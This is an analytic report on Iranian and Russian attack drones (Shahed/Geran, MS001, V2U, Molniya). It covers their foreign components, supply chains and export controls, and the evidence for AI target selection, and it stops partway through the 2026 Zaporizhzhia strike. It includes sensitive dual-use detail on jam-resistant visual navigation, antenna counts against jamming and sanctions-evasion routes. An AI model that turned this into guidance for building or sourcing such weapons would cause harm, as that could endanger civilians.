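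In December 2024 the US Justice Department charged two men with conspiring to send American electronics to Iran. Mohammad Abedini's Tehran company makes a drone navigation module called Sepehr, and Mahdi Sadeghi was an engineer at a Massachusetts chip company. Prosecutors alleged that Abedini had used a Swiss company as a front and that his module had guided the drone that killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024. Italian police arrested Abedini in Milan, but Italy released him in January 2025, before he could be tried in the United States. The charges fit the pattern in CAR's sample, in which Iranian firms build the modules and foreign firms make the chips.

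### Sahara Thunder and the Alabuga factory

Iran delivered its first Shaheds to Russia in August 2022. About two months after the first one was recovered in Ukraine, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drones in Russia. The factory is in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan, east of Moscow. The authorities founded the zone in 2006 to attract Western investors, and it began producing drones after those companies left following the invasion.

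An Iranian company called Sahara Thunder handled much of the business. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2024 and described it as a front for Iran's defence ministry. US officials said it had been central to financing the sale of thousands of Shaheds to Russia and to setting up production at Alabuga. Leaked emails from February 2023, which Hayes and CAR cite, show that Sahara Thunder signed several agreements to supply Alabuga with components and metals. Russia paid partly in gold, through an intermediary in the United Arab Emirates. Ships, some with their tracking systems off, then carried the more advanced components across the Caspian Sea.

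Russia knew who was selling, but the name of a trading company on the contracts made the link to the Iranian defence ministry less obvious to banks, insurers and shippers. Militarnyi reports that Russia paid $193,000 for each Shahed-136 in 2022, while Vlasiuk has put the cost of an Iranian drone at $30,000. If both figures are about right, Iran made a large profit on each drone.

Russia learned to make the drone in stages. Leaked Alabuga documents show that Iran sent about 600 disassembled drones in early 2023 for Russian workers to assemble, according to the Associated Press' *Drone debris found in Ukraine indicates Russia is using new technology*. Alabuga then began making the drones itself and adapted the design in 2024. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Alabuga made at least 4,700 drones between January and August of that year.

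Kupol opened a separate production line in Izhevsk in 2023. Its engineers replaced the honeycomb lining with foam, the Iranian satellite receiver with a Russian one, and the Iranian flight controller with a simpler Russian board. Russia still depended on foreign parts after these changes. According to the Ukrainian intelligence representative, Chinese parts now make up most of the foreign electronics in the Garpiya. American parts still have the largest share in some other Russian attack drones.

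Iran also remained involved after Russia had its own factories. In September 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found Iranian-made warheads in some Russian-made Geran-2s, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 foreign components identified in Russian drones and missiles* (2025). Two months later the agency published details of the parts in the Shahed-107, a different Iranian design that Russia had begun to use. The parts came from companies in the United States, Switzerland, China, Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Ireland, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's intelligence reveals components of Russia's new Shahed UAV* (2025).

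### The Geran family

Russia has changed the drone faster than Iran did. The main versions are below. Most of the details come from Bondar and Errera. The Geran-3's speed comes from Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence shows Russian jet drone components* (2025), and the K5-K's speed comes from UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. Both articles relay Ukrainian military intelligence.

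| Version | Origin | Engine | Speed and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 | Shahed-136, first from Iran and then from Alabuga | Piston engine, a Limbach copy | About half the top speed of the Geran-3; delta wing |
| Garpiya (K series) | Kupol's version of the Shahed-136 | Chinese Limbach-type piston engine | Delta wing with a foam-filled body |
| Geran-3 | Russian version of the jet-powered Shahed-238 | Chinese Telefly JT80 jet | 300–370 km/h; same airframe as the Geran-2 |
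| Geran-4 | Russian redesign, 2026 | More powerful Telefly jet | Up to 500 km/h; stronger delta wing |
| Geran-5 | Russian redesign, 2026 | Telefly jet | Shaped like a cruise missile |
| Geran-5 K5-K | Shorter Geran-5, autumn 2026 | Jet | Cruises above 450 km/h; 90 kg warhead |

Jet engines help the drones outrun interceptors, but the original airframe was not strong enough for hard manoeuvres at the higher speed. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in August 2026 that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3 as factories switched to the redesigned models. Even the newest versions depend on foreign electronics, and the agency identified 93 such components in a K5-K that had landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field.

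Many of the changes made before 2026 added commercial products to the old airframe. The satellite antenna is the clearest example. An antenna with four receiving elements can resist three sources of jamming, and one with eight can resist seven. The original Iranian unit had four elements. By the end of 2025, some Gerans had Russian or Chinese antennas with 16, as engineers responded to stronger Ukrainian jamming. Jamming still works, and a Ukrainian Air Force official said in early 2026 that it could neutralise nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks.

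The radio link began as a makeshift experiment. In November 2023 Ukrainian forces found a Geran with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. By early 2025 two series of the drone had a standard unit with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and two modems from the Chinese company ZTE. In the summer of 2025 Russia added Chinese mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals for the others. Operators in Russia could then watch video from a drone and steer it far beyond the range of a single transmitter if enough other drones were in the air.

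Drone makers fitted cameras in several positions. These ranged from cheap security cameras to the Honpho TS130C-01, a Chinese thermal model with a laser rangefinder and some built-in machine vision. Some Gerans could now circle, look for targets and change course on a person's command. An operator with a video link can do this without an Nvidia computer on the drone.

New parts also go into combat quickly. A drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025 had a satellite receiver installed on 8 October. That week is measured from assembly, while CAR's three months began when a supplier made the part, so the two intervals are not comparable.

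### The MS001

On 19 June 2025 the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, published photographs of an unusual Shahed, serial number MS001, that had come down in the Sumy region of north-eastern Ukraine. It contained an infrared camera, a radio modem, a jam-resistant satellite antenna and an Nvidia computer. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine later listed the computer in its components database as *Computer module NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit* (2025).

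A developer kit is an edge module on a ready-made board with ordinary sockets, which Nvidia sells to people who are learning or building prototypes. The kit went on sale in 2023, after the United States restricted exports to Iran and Russia. A factory preparing to make thousands of drones would more likely buy bare modules and design its own board, so the kit suggests a prototype or a small batch, as does the serial number.

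Ukrainian military intelligence judged from the body's materials and the design and layout of the electronics that the drone came from Iran, though some changes might reflect joint Russian and Iranian work, according to Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*. Beskrestnov told the Associated Press that the drone was white, unlike most Russian ones, had no Russian markings inside, and carried stickers that followed Iran's usual labelling system. Other experts told the agency that the labels were consistent with Iranian production but not conclusive. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi's first report on the wreckage, *Russia Uses New Shahed With Thermal Imaging in Ukraine*, also pointed to the Latin letters in the serial number and an antenna that differed from Russian ones.

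Beskrestnov counted eight antenna elements, but Ukrainian military intelligence described an eight-channel receiver with a four-element antenna for two satellite frequency bands. Four elements working in two bands would give eight channels, so both may have been describing the same unit. Fabian Hinz, a missile expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told the Associated Press that such advanced antennas had previously appeared on Iranian missiles for the Houthis but not on drones in Ukraine. This is weaker evidence of Iranian origin if the antenna had only four elements, but the materials, layout and labels still point to Iran.

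The Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov wrote on LinkedIn that Russia was field-testing the MS001, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. This is consistent with the drone's Iranian origin. Experts told the Associated Press it was quite possible that Iran had sold the drone to Russia for a combat test, which would give Russia a new weapon to try and let Iran learn how it performed against modern air defences.

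If Iran did build the drone, the computer may never have passed through Russia's supply network before assembly. An Iranian buyer would have had to obtain it despite a separate US embargo, much older than the controls on Russia. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its Jetson Orin modules were consumer-grade products and not available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor who broke US export rules. Its reply does not cover retail sales to buyers who then pass the kit on.

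Klochkov made the strongest claim, writing that the drone found targets without coordinates, picked the most valuable one and struck without outside commands. Ukrainian military intelligence was more cautious. It said that the drone's computer module compared camera images with models stored on board for "re-aiming or target selection in automatic mode", in the words of UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed 136*. As with descriptions of the Lancet, the wording matters, because only "target selection" would mean that the machine chose what to hit.

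A Ukrainian military channel compared the module to a missile's homing head, which steers the missile on to its target at the end of the flight, according to UAS Vision's *Russia's New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*. The Associated Press reported that the module could help the drone navigate when jamming cut its communications. Beskrestnov suggested that Russia might use the drone against critical infrastructure such as electricity pylons. Experts noted that an operator in Russia could give the drone a new target by radio.

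The parts could do all of these jobs. The infrared camera and computer show that the builders intended some form of machine vision, and the radio link shows that they also wanted to involve a person, at least when the link worked. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes the teardown but reports neither recovered code nor an attack in which no operator could have taken part. The agency's specialists may have examined the stored models without publishing them, which would explain the confident wording of their statement. Without that evidence, target selection is a plausible capability that has not been observed.

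Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance* identifies the MS001 as a probable variant of the Shahed-236, a drone with its own targeting system. A 2022 document on Iran's plans for the Shahed-236 describes an attack drone, a second drone to relay signals and a mobile control station. It gives a range of 220 km under an operator's control and more than 1,000 km in autonomous mode. The autonomous range is probably longer because the drone doesn't have to stay in radio contact. A drone could fly that far by satellite navigation alone, so the figure is little evidence that it chooses its own targets.

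The document put the price for Russia at about $900,000, more than four times what it had paid for a Shahed-136. Even if that included licensing or setting up production, it was a high price for a weapon that Russia used by the hundred in a night. Beskrestnov found the MS001's electronics so expensive that he could not explain why Russia had used it. Russia does not seem to have made the MS001 a standard model. Bondar and Errera's history of the Geran up to September 2026 does not mention it, and when Militarnyi listed Russian weapons with Jetson modules in November 2026, its Shahed example was still the one from June 2025.

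### Cameras that read the ground

Since then, machine vision has spread through the Geran family mainly as a navigation aid. Ukrainian military intelligence found a visual navigation system called Susanin first in the Geran-4 and then in the K5-K. Susanin stores images of the ground in a small on-board computer. The K5-K uses a dual-band camera instead of a conventional optical sensor.

Russian and Ukrainian accounts agree on Susanin's basic function. In September 2026 the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing military channels, gave the same description and likened the system to one on the Kh-101, a much more expensive Russian cruise missile. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, compares Susanin to DSMAC, an American system for matching scenes on the ground. She notes that Susanin can keep the weapon accurate both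 en route and during its final approach, though Ukraine already has some countermeasures.

A Geran with Susanin still attacks a place that a person picked, but it is useful to Russia because jamming satellite signals no longer protects that place as well. The software needs landmarks it can see, which also changes the possible defences. An adviser to Ukraine's president warned in October that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force Ukraine to reconsider blackouts, starting with the lights on roads and highways (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*).

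Another new unit, the MOKH module, improves navigation without a camera. It combines readings from a central sensor and sensors in each wing to measure the drone's movement more precisely. The Ukrainian intelligence representative said the drone would be less accurate in this mode than with satellite signals but could still reach the target area.

Russia has also equipped some Geran-2s to find targets without cameras. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (August 2026) documents parts of a passive radar seeker that detects emissions from radars and air-defence systems so that the drone can attack them. If the seeker works as the agency describes, the drone can strike a radar whose exact position nobody entered before launch. Like the Israeli Harpy, it would select its own target without needing a neural network.

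Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, predicted in October 2026 that Gerans with AI would be able to find and attack trains, warehouses and vehicles on their own. The Chinese thermal camera and the mesh radio can already capture and send images. A drone would also need a computer and a trained detector, both of which Russia has put on smaller drones.

### Iran's drones in the 2026 fighting

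Iran itself used Shaheds against the United States, Israel and their partners in 2026. Strider reports that from early March, Iran's allies in Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria also attacked American and Israeli targets. Vlasiuk said that Iranian drones had stopped construction at a liquefied natural gas plant in Qatar, and cited this to argue that components can cause enormous economic damage.

Neither Vlasiuk nor Strider attributed the drones' success to AI. Strider describes the Shahed-136 as a low-flying weapon with satellite guidance, and coordinates would have been enough to hit a fixed target like a gas plant. But neither account rests on a published teardown of a drone from the 2026 attacks, so both are weak evidence about what the drones had on board. Judging by the MS001, Iran was probably able to put an Nvidia computer and an infrared camera in a Shahed by mid-2025. Wreckage from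 the Gulf and Israel could show whether Iran did so in the drones it launched itself, but the governments that hold it are not the ones that have supplied most of the evidence so far.

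## The V2U: an American computer in a mostly Chinese drone

The evidence for autonomous target selection is stronger for the V2U than for the Lancet or the MS001, because Ukrainian specialists have recovered some V2Us with no radio through which a person could have steered them. The V2U is a small, winged loitering munition that a crew launches from a catapult. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, which relays figures from Ukrainian military intelligence, it has a wingspan of 1.2 metres, carries up to 3.5 kg and cruises at 60 km/h for up to an hour. It can cover about 60 km, or less if it circles to look for a target.

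Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed the drone at a "Tanker Day" event in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Photographs from the event, credited partly to the regional news agency Tatar-inform, show cadets with what appear to be V2Us, so not all the evidence that the drone exists comes from Ukraine. It was first known to be used in combat in February 2025, in the Sumy region. By mid-May the electronics expert Beskrestnov, who had inspected recovered examples, estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. A petrol version has a range of at least 100 km. In June 2025 it was still unclear which company had developed the drone.

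### The parts list

Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on 9 June 2025. The table combines details from coverage of those findings in Militarnyi, Long War Journal, Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* and SMG Conferences' *AI-Enabled Russian Loitering Munition Built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel Components*.

| Part | Maker or model | Country |
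|---|---|---|
| AI computer | Nvidia Jetson Orin | United States |
| Board that holds the computer | Leetop | China |
| Electric motor | Shanghai Dualsky Models | China |
| Motor speed controller | T-Motor | China |
| Servos, batteries, satellite receiver, laser sensor, 128-gigabyte drive | Various | China |
| Image sensor | Sony IMX477 | Japan |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth card | Intel AC-8265 | United States |
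| Relay | TE Connectivity | Ireland |
| Microcontroller | Not named | Switzerland |
| Mobile modem and router | Microdrive Tandem-4GS-OEM-11 | Russia, with Chinese components |

Dualsky and T-Motor sell to hobbyists who build model aircraft and drones. The Sony sensor is also used in a popular Raspberry Pi camera, and the Intel card is an ordinary laptop part. The modem carried a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator.

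A Jetson module has to plug into a carrier board, which supplies power and connects it to the camera and the rest of the drone. The MS001 had Nvidia's developer kit, whereas the V2U's builders paired a module with a Chinese board made for industrial use. The industrial board looks more like preparation for a production run, although Bondar also mentions a developer kit from a V2U, so the builders may have used both.

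Ukrainian military intelligence identified the board as the Leetop A203, while Long War Journal and Bondar call it the A603, which Leetop sells for use with two of Nvidia's smaller modules, the Orin Nano and the Orin NX. If the board was an A603, the V2U did not have the much faster AGX Orin. The price is also uncertain. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives $249, but that was Nvidia's price for an Orin Nano developer kit, and a module that a trader resold to Russia may have cost much more.

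The agency also listed the Russian firm Khimevraziya and two Chinese firms, Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology, as key suppliers, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Ukraine later sanctioned 55 companies and other entities, ten of them Chinese, for their part in supplying Russian drones, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine sanctions Russia’s international AI drone networks* reported. Ukrainian sanctions probably do little harm to a Chinese electronics firm unless larger markets copy them.

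All the published teardown evidence comes from three Ukrainian sources: military intelligence, Beskrestnov and a foundation that buys equipment for the army. Long War Journal and Bondar, both American, relied on this evidence and did not examine a drone themselves.

### Flying by pictures of the ground

The V2U has only one satellite-navigation module, while Gerans have arrays with up to 16 antenna elements to resist jamming. Ukrainian military intelligence took the single module as a likely sign that the designers had given up on satellite navigation near the front. The receiver may still be useful just after launch, or wherever there is no jamming.

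The agency thinks the drone relies mainly on visual navigation, which would work roughly as follows. Before launch, the crew copies pictures of the ground with known coordinates on to the drive. Its 128 gigabytes would hold about 10,000 square kilometres at half a metre per pixel, even without compression. In flight, the accelerometers and gyroscopes give a rough position, which the software uses to choose the part of the stored map to search. The software has to bring the new camera image to the same scale and orientation as the map, then slide it across the search area until the two match. The distance between that spot and the estimated position is the navigation error, and the flight controller corrects for it.

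To get an image's scale right, the software needs the drone's height. With a lens that has a 60-degree view, an image taken from 100 metres covers about 115 metres of ground, and one from 300 metres covers about 350. The V2U's downward-pointing laser sensor could supply the height.

Beskrestnov suggested that the drone could also use the laser to record how the ground rises and falls along its path and look for the same profile in a stored height map, as some cruise missiles do. This method needs hills or valleys, and much of eastern Ukraine is flat farmland. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, a British assessment of June 2025, left open whether the sensor did this or only measured height. Bondar calls the sensor a laser altimeter and connects it with long flights at low altitude.

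Calibre Defence also pointed out that computer vision becomes unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. A village that appears intact on the map may be rubble when the drone flies over it, so the crew needs recent pictures. Russia's reconnaissance version of the V2U could take them. Hubina (2025), in *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield*, relayed Beskrestnov's report that this version had appeared on all fronts that August. It lands by parachute, so it can bring its images home without a radio. Bondar adds that extra batteries replace the warhead, so it can stay in the air longer.

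### One drone with a link, another without

Early accounts of the V2U say an operator controlled it through the mobile network, while later ones say it had no link to an operator. Both are probably right, because they describe drones recovered at different times.

| Drones recovered | Link to an operator | Account |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Mobile modem with a Ukrainian SIM card | Ukrainian military intelligence, in Defence Blog |
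| June and July 2025 | Mobile modem | Bondar |
| At least three, from about August 2025 | None | Beskrestnov, in Mezha |
| October and November 2025 | None | Bondar |
| February 2026 | Chinese mesh radio | Beskrestnov, in Militarnyi |

The first version had a modem that sent video and received commands through Ukraine's mobile network, so a Russian operator could fly the drone by its camera far beyond the range of his own transmitter. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reported Beskrestnov's discovery that the modem was no longer under the top cover. He said electronic warfare could no longer suppress the drone's control or navigation, because there was nothing to suppress. The designers may also have removed the modem because a mobile operator can block a SIM card it identifies as hostile.

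Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* later reported a V2U that again had a radio, a mesh type that Russia also fits to Shaheds and Molniyas. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones* dates Beskrestnov's statement to 26 February 2026. He also recalled an intelligence report that Russia was negotiating with a Chinese factory for hundreds of thousands of such modems. He had thought the number unrealistic, but now found the modems everywhere. Cawley's *Chinese-made mesh modems are giving Russian drones longer-range control over Ukraine* (October 2026) described them as a way to extend an operator's reach.

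Bondar's study appeared two months after the mesh radio was reported and does not mention it. It treats the removal of the modem as a clear move towards full autonomy, and concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. The discovery of the radio in February weakens the idea of a one-way trend. Russia may be making both versions, or it may have decided that keeping an operator connected to the drone was worth the risk of jamming. No published count shows how many V2Us of each type Russia has launched.

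### Did it choose its own targets?

A person cannot steer a V2U that has no radio to its target, but this does not prove that the drone selected the target. With visual navigation, it could fly to a point that its crew entered before launch, as a Geran does. The argument that the V2U selects its own targets therefore depends on its software.

There is more evidence about the V2U's software than about the Lancet's. Bondar refers to an analysis of recovered software, which suggested that the developers were also working on a cargo version, and writes that the drone reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a free object detector available since 2020. Bondar also says that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which gives every object it finds a class label. The phrase would suit the simple tracker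 on the Molniya. If the V2U runs YOLOv5, its developers could have programmed it to attack anything with a particular label, such as "truck".

Ukrainian military intelligence said in a statement that the V2U had the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency was more cautious in its database entry, where it wrote that the drone can detect and recognise objects, with "automatic targeting possible" (as relayed by SMG Conferences).

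The best-known attack took place in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, and Beskrestnov reported it on 24 May 2025. Seven V2Us formed a circle above the village, then dived. He said they had apparently detected a group of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, and selected them as targets. In Bondar's later account, the drones deviated from a planned mission to make the attack. But every V2U that Bondar records from June and July still had a mobile modem, so operators could have been watching the video from Velykyi Burluk and chosen the market themselves. Bondar cites both this attack and the lack of modems in later V2Us as evidence of full autonomy, although the two appear to involve different versions of the drone.

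If the software did choose the market, it may have mistaken civilian cars for military ones. Long War Journal suggests the developers may instead have deliberately included civilian vehicles as targets, because soldiers on both sides drive them. Calibre Defence thought a detector could easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, since little else looks like them. But such equipment mostly stays away from the front line, and a drone can hardly tell a soldier's car from a civilian's unless it sees who gets in. Calibre Defence concluded that nobody could judge how useful the targeting was without knowing what the developers had trained it to attack. The drone's ability to navigate despite jamming was a more immediate problem for Ukraine.

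The V2U can still be shot down. It flies at 60 km/h, which is slow for an aircraft, and Ukrainian crews have destroyed some with interceptor drones. According to Long War Journal, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun training the V2U to dodge interceptors.

### Coloured wings

Some V2Us have bright colours painted on their wings, which differ from drone to drone. Beskrestnov believes that the drones use them to recognise one another and keep formation. In Bondar's more detailed account, six or seven drones fly at staggered heights so that each can see others. An onboard network identifies a neighbour by its markings, and the neighbour's position in the image gives its direction. If one drone disappears, the rest can treat this as a sign of a threat, scatter and regroup. This coordination needs no radio, so jammers cannot interrupt it.

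Bondar accepts the rest of the V2U's autonomy more readily but calls this part inferential. Detectors such as YOLOv5 usually shrink an image to 640 pixels across before analysing it. With a 60-degree lens, a 1.2-metre wing 100 metres away would then be only about seven pixels wide, too few to identify a painted pattern reliably. At 30 metres it would be about 22 pixels wide, which is more workable. The drones would therefore have to fly close together or examine parts of the image at full resolution. A forward-looking camera also cannot see a drone behind it.

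The circle over Velykyi Burluk has simpler explanations. Seven drones with the same route would arrive at the same place and might circle there by default. The drones could also have communicated through their mobile modems or Wi-Fi cards, as Long War Journal suggested. The paint might have helped crews tell the drones apart on the ground or in video. Specialists could search the recovered software for a detector trained to recognise other V2Us, which would be strong evidence for Bondar's version.

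### What comes almost only from China

Ukrainian military intelligence found that most of the V2U's components were Chinese, but Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the AI-related hardware in Bondar's sample from Russian drones. The figures differ because Bondar left out motors, batteries and servos, where China is strongest. Within the sample, Chinese firms made about 16 percent of the sensors, their largest share of any category, while Swiss firms made more than a fifth of the processors. China is also the main channel through which Western chips, including American ones, reach Russia.

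A study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, examines China's position in more detail. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, interviewed 18 specialists in the design, manufacture and use of multirotor drones. China supplies about 80 percent of the world market for these drones and their components, and Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are used throughout the industry. The V2U has fixed wings, but Tollast notes that larger types such as the Lancet and Molniya share some of the same parts.

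The hardest parts to replace are the magnets in the motors. Small electric motors rely on strong neodymium-iron-boron magnets, and China dominates rare-earth mining, processing and magnet manufacturing. Other countries can make motors, such as the Czech one in early Lancets, but their manufacturers still need magnets. Makers of electric cars and many other civilian products compete for the same supply. Some non-Chinese drone components cost up to ten times as much as the Chinese ones.

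Production elsewhere is small. Three leading American makers together produced about 48,000 multirotor drones a year in mid-2025, and Taiwan expected to make 10,000 tactical drones that year. Ukraine planned to obtain 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the combined American and Taiwanese output would have supplied it for less than five days. Ukraine therefore depends on Chinese parts much as Russia does.

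### Beijing's own controls

On paper, China's export controls on drones treat both sides in the war alike. From September 2023 its commerce ministry required licences for certain drone engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment. It also forbade exporters to sell any civilian drone, listed or not, if they knew the buyer would use it for military purposes, an end-use control much like the Western ones. In 2024 the ministry dropped its temporary limits on some consumer drones but kept the ban on exports for military use.

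These rules probably did not cover most of the parts in a V2U. The licences apply to higher-grade equipment, and hobby motors and small servos are neither on the list nor complete drones. A Chinese trader could therefore sell such parts to a Russian company without breaking the drone rules, especially if the buyer did not mention weapons. The roughly 50-horsepower engine that Xiamen Limbach sold for the Garpiya is much more likely to have needed a licence. Either the Chinese authorities approved the engine sales, or the rules did not stop them.

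China also controls some of the raw materials. It has restricted exports of germanium, a metal used in thermal cameras, since August 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for magnets that contain certain scarce rare earths. Licensing lets officials decide case by case, and Tollast argues that they have used this power unevenly. China was limiting or closely scrutinising Ukraine's access to magnets while the flow of drone parts to Russia grew and Chinese firms helped with assembly there. UNITED24 Media reports that Chinese shipments of fibre-optic cable to Russia had risen nearly tenfold by August 2025. Some of that cable may be for ordinary telecommunications, but Russia also uses a lot of it to steer drones.

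The Chinese government says that it strictly controls dual-use exports and does not arm either side. Its treatment of the American drone maker Skydio shows that it can cut off drone parts. In December 2024, according to Tollast, China held back batteries from the company. Skydio also uses Nvidia's Jetson, as Calibre Defence notes, so its drones, like the V2U, combined an American computer with Chinese components. More than a year after Skydio lost its battery supply, Ukrainian specialists were still finding Chinese parts in V2Us.

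### Could a Chinese computer replace the Jetson?

Several Chinese companies make small AI processors that could do at least part of the Jetson's work. Makers rate these processors by the number of simple 8-bit operations they perform per second, but the ratings are only roughly comparable because each maker measures differently. Nvidia originally rated the Orin Nano and Orin NX at 20 to 100 trillion operations per second, depending on the version, and later raised the figures with a software update.

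| Processor or module | Maker's rating, trillion operations per second | Share of the fastest Orin NX |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Orin NX, fastest version | 100 | — |
| Sophgo BM1684X | 32 | About a third |
| Huawei Atlas 200 series | About 20 | A fifth |
| Nvidia Orin Nano, slowest version | 20 | A fifth |
| Rockchip RK3588 | 6 | About a seventeenth |

Having less computing power might make little difference to the V2U's reported detector. A small detector needs only about half a trillion operations a second, and even the Rockchip processor is rated at 12 times that. The difference would matter more when the drone had to do more at once. Doubling the width and height of the image, which helps the network spot a vehicle from farther away, takes four times as much computation, and visual navigation also needs processor time. A drone with less computing power would probably recognise objects at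 shorter range or check fewer images per second.

Switching would also take engineering work. Nvidia's programming tools are widely used, and developers tend to write for its hardware first, so a team that changed processors would have to convert its networks and test them again. The supply of Chinese-designed chips is not always secure either, because Chinese companies have often had their more advanced chips made in Taiwan or South Korea.

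The V2U's builders seem to have wanted the Jetson enough to get round an American embargo. They bought the motor, the drive and even the board under the computer from Chinese firms, and could presumably have bought a Chinese processor too, but every published account of the V2U's computer names Nvidia. Tighter control of Jetsons would therefore be more likely to force Russia into some months of redesign and some loss of performance than to deprive the V2U of its AI.

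## The Molniya strikes on Zaporizhzhia in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Russia began using Molniya drones that, like the much more expensive V2U, carry a camera and a computer and have no link to an operator. On 6 July one of these drones exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had used AI to pick its target. Other news organisations repeated the findings, but their accounts differ on how much of the attack was autonomous.

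### A cheap drone from volunteer workshops

According to Bondar, civilian engineers and volunteers built the first Molniya ("Lightning") drones in garages and talked directly to the soldiers who flew them. Once the drone had proved useful, the Russian government paid for larger-scale production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge. Reports of the Molniya's use in combat began in May 2024. The designers wanted a cheap substitute for loitering munitions such as the Lancet, and they used foam, plywood and ordinary civilian electronics that sanctions could not easily cut off.

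The Molniya-1 carries a few kilograms of explosive for 30 to 40 km. The Molniya-2 has two engines and can reach 80 km, and the Molniya-2R is a reconnaissance version that reportedly uses a Starlink satellite link. Since 2021, Kronshtadt has used the same name for a different drone, a small one meant to fly alongside its large Grom aircraft.

Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Cheaper, faster* (2026) that by April 2026 Russian forces were using fewer expensive strike drones and more Molniyas all along the front. In June the Russian state company Rostec offered the Molniya for export at an exhibition in Belarus.

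The number of Molniyas Russia launches is unclear. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov said Ukraine shot down 30,000 a month, or about 1,000 a day. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) put launches in the Zaporizhzhia direction at no more than 10 a day. Both figures could be right only if about one Molniya in a hundred flew there, which seems low for an active part of the front. Neither figure separates the AI version from the ordinary one.

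### From May to July

Ukrainian jammers can break an ordinary Molniya's radio link, and detectors can pick up its signal and warn people nearby, but neither works against a Molniya without a radio.

Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The public learned of them around 1 July, when Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna, had hit a Ukrainian military facility. He had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U, and he believed Russia was using that drone to train its neural network. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes him as writing that navigation, the search for a target and the attack "will become fully autonomous".

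His statements grew stronger within days. On 3 July he said that Russia had begun to use the autonomous version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, according to *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026). On 7 July he told NV that Russia was using AI on Molniyas on all fronts. He said they had neither antennas nor satellite navigation and usually ran YOLOv5, the free object detector that Bondar also reported on the V2U. He has inspected many Russian drones and was right early about the V2U, but he gave no count to support "en masse". Levytska also noted that autonomous target selection was only in the early stages of combat testing in both countries.

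YOLOv5 would be a change from the simple tracker that Bondar described on mass-produced Molniyas, though the airframe could stay the same. A detector can search for a kind of object without anyone first marking one in the video.

Euromaidan Press reported on 9 July that Ivan Fedorov, head of the Zaporizhzhia regional administration, had announced the first confirmed interception of the new version. The crews used small interceptor drones from the Ukrainian company General Cherry, which fly into their targets and so do not depend on jamming. Beskrestnov said the Molniya had a separate explosive circuit that would destroy it if someone opened the top cover. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, Russia's 50th Varyag brigade was the main operator, working alongside Rubicon, a unit that tests new drones.

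### The strike of 6 July

The drone came down at the gas station in the afternoon. Fedorov said that day that it had killed two people and injured nine, including an eight-year-old boy, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

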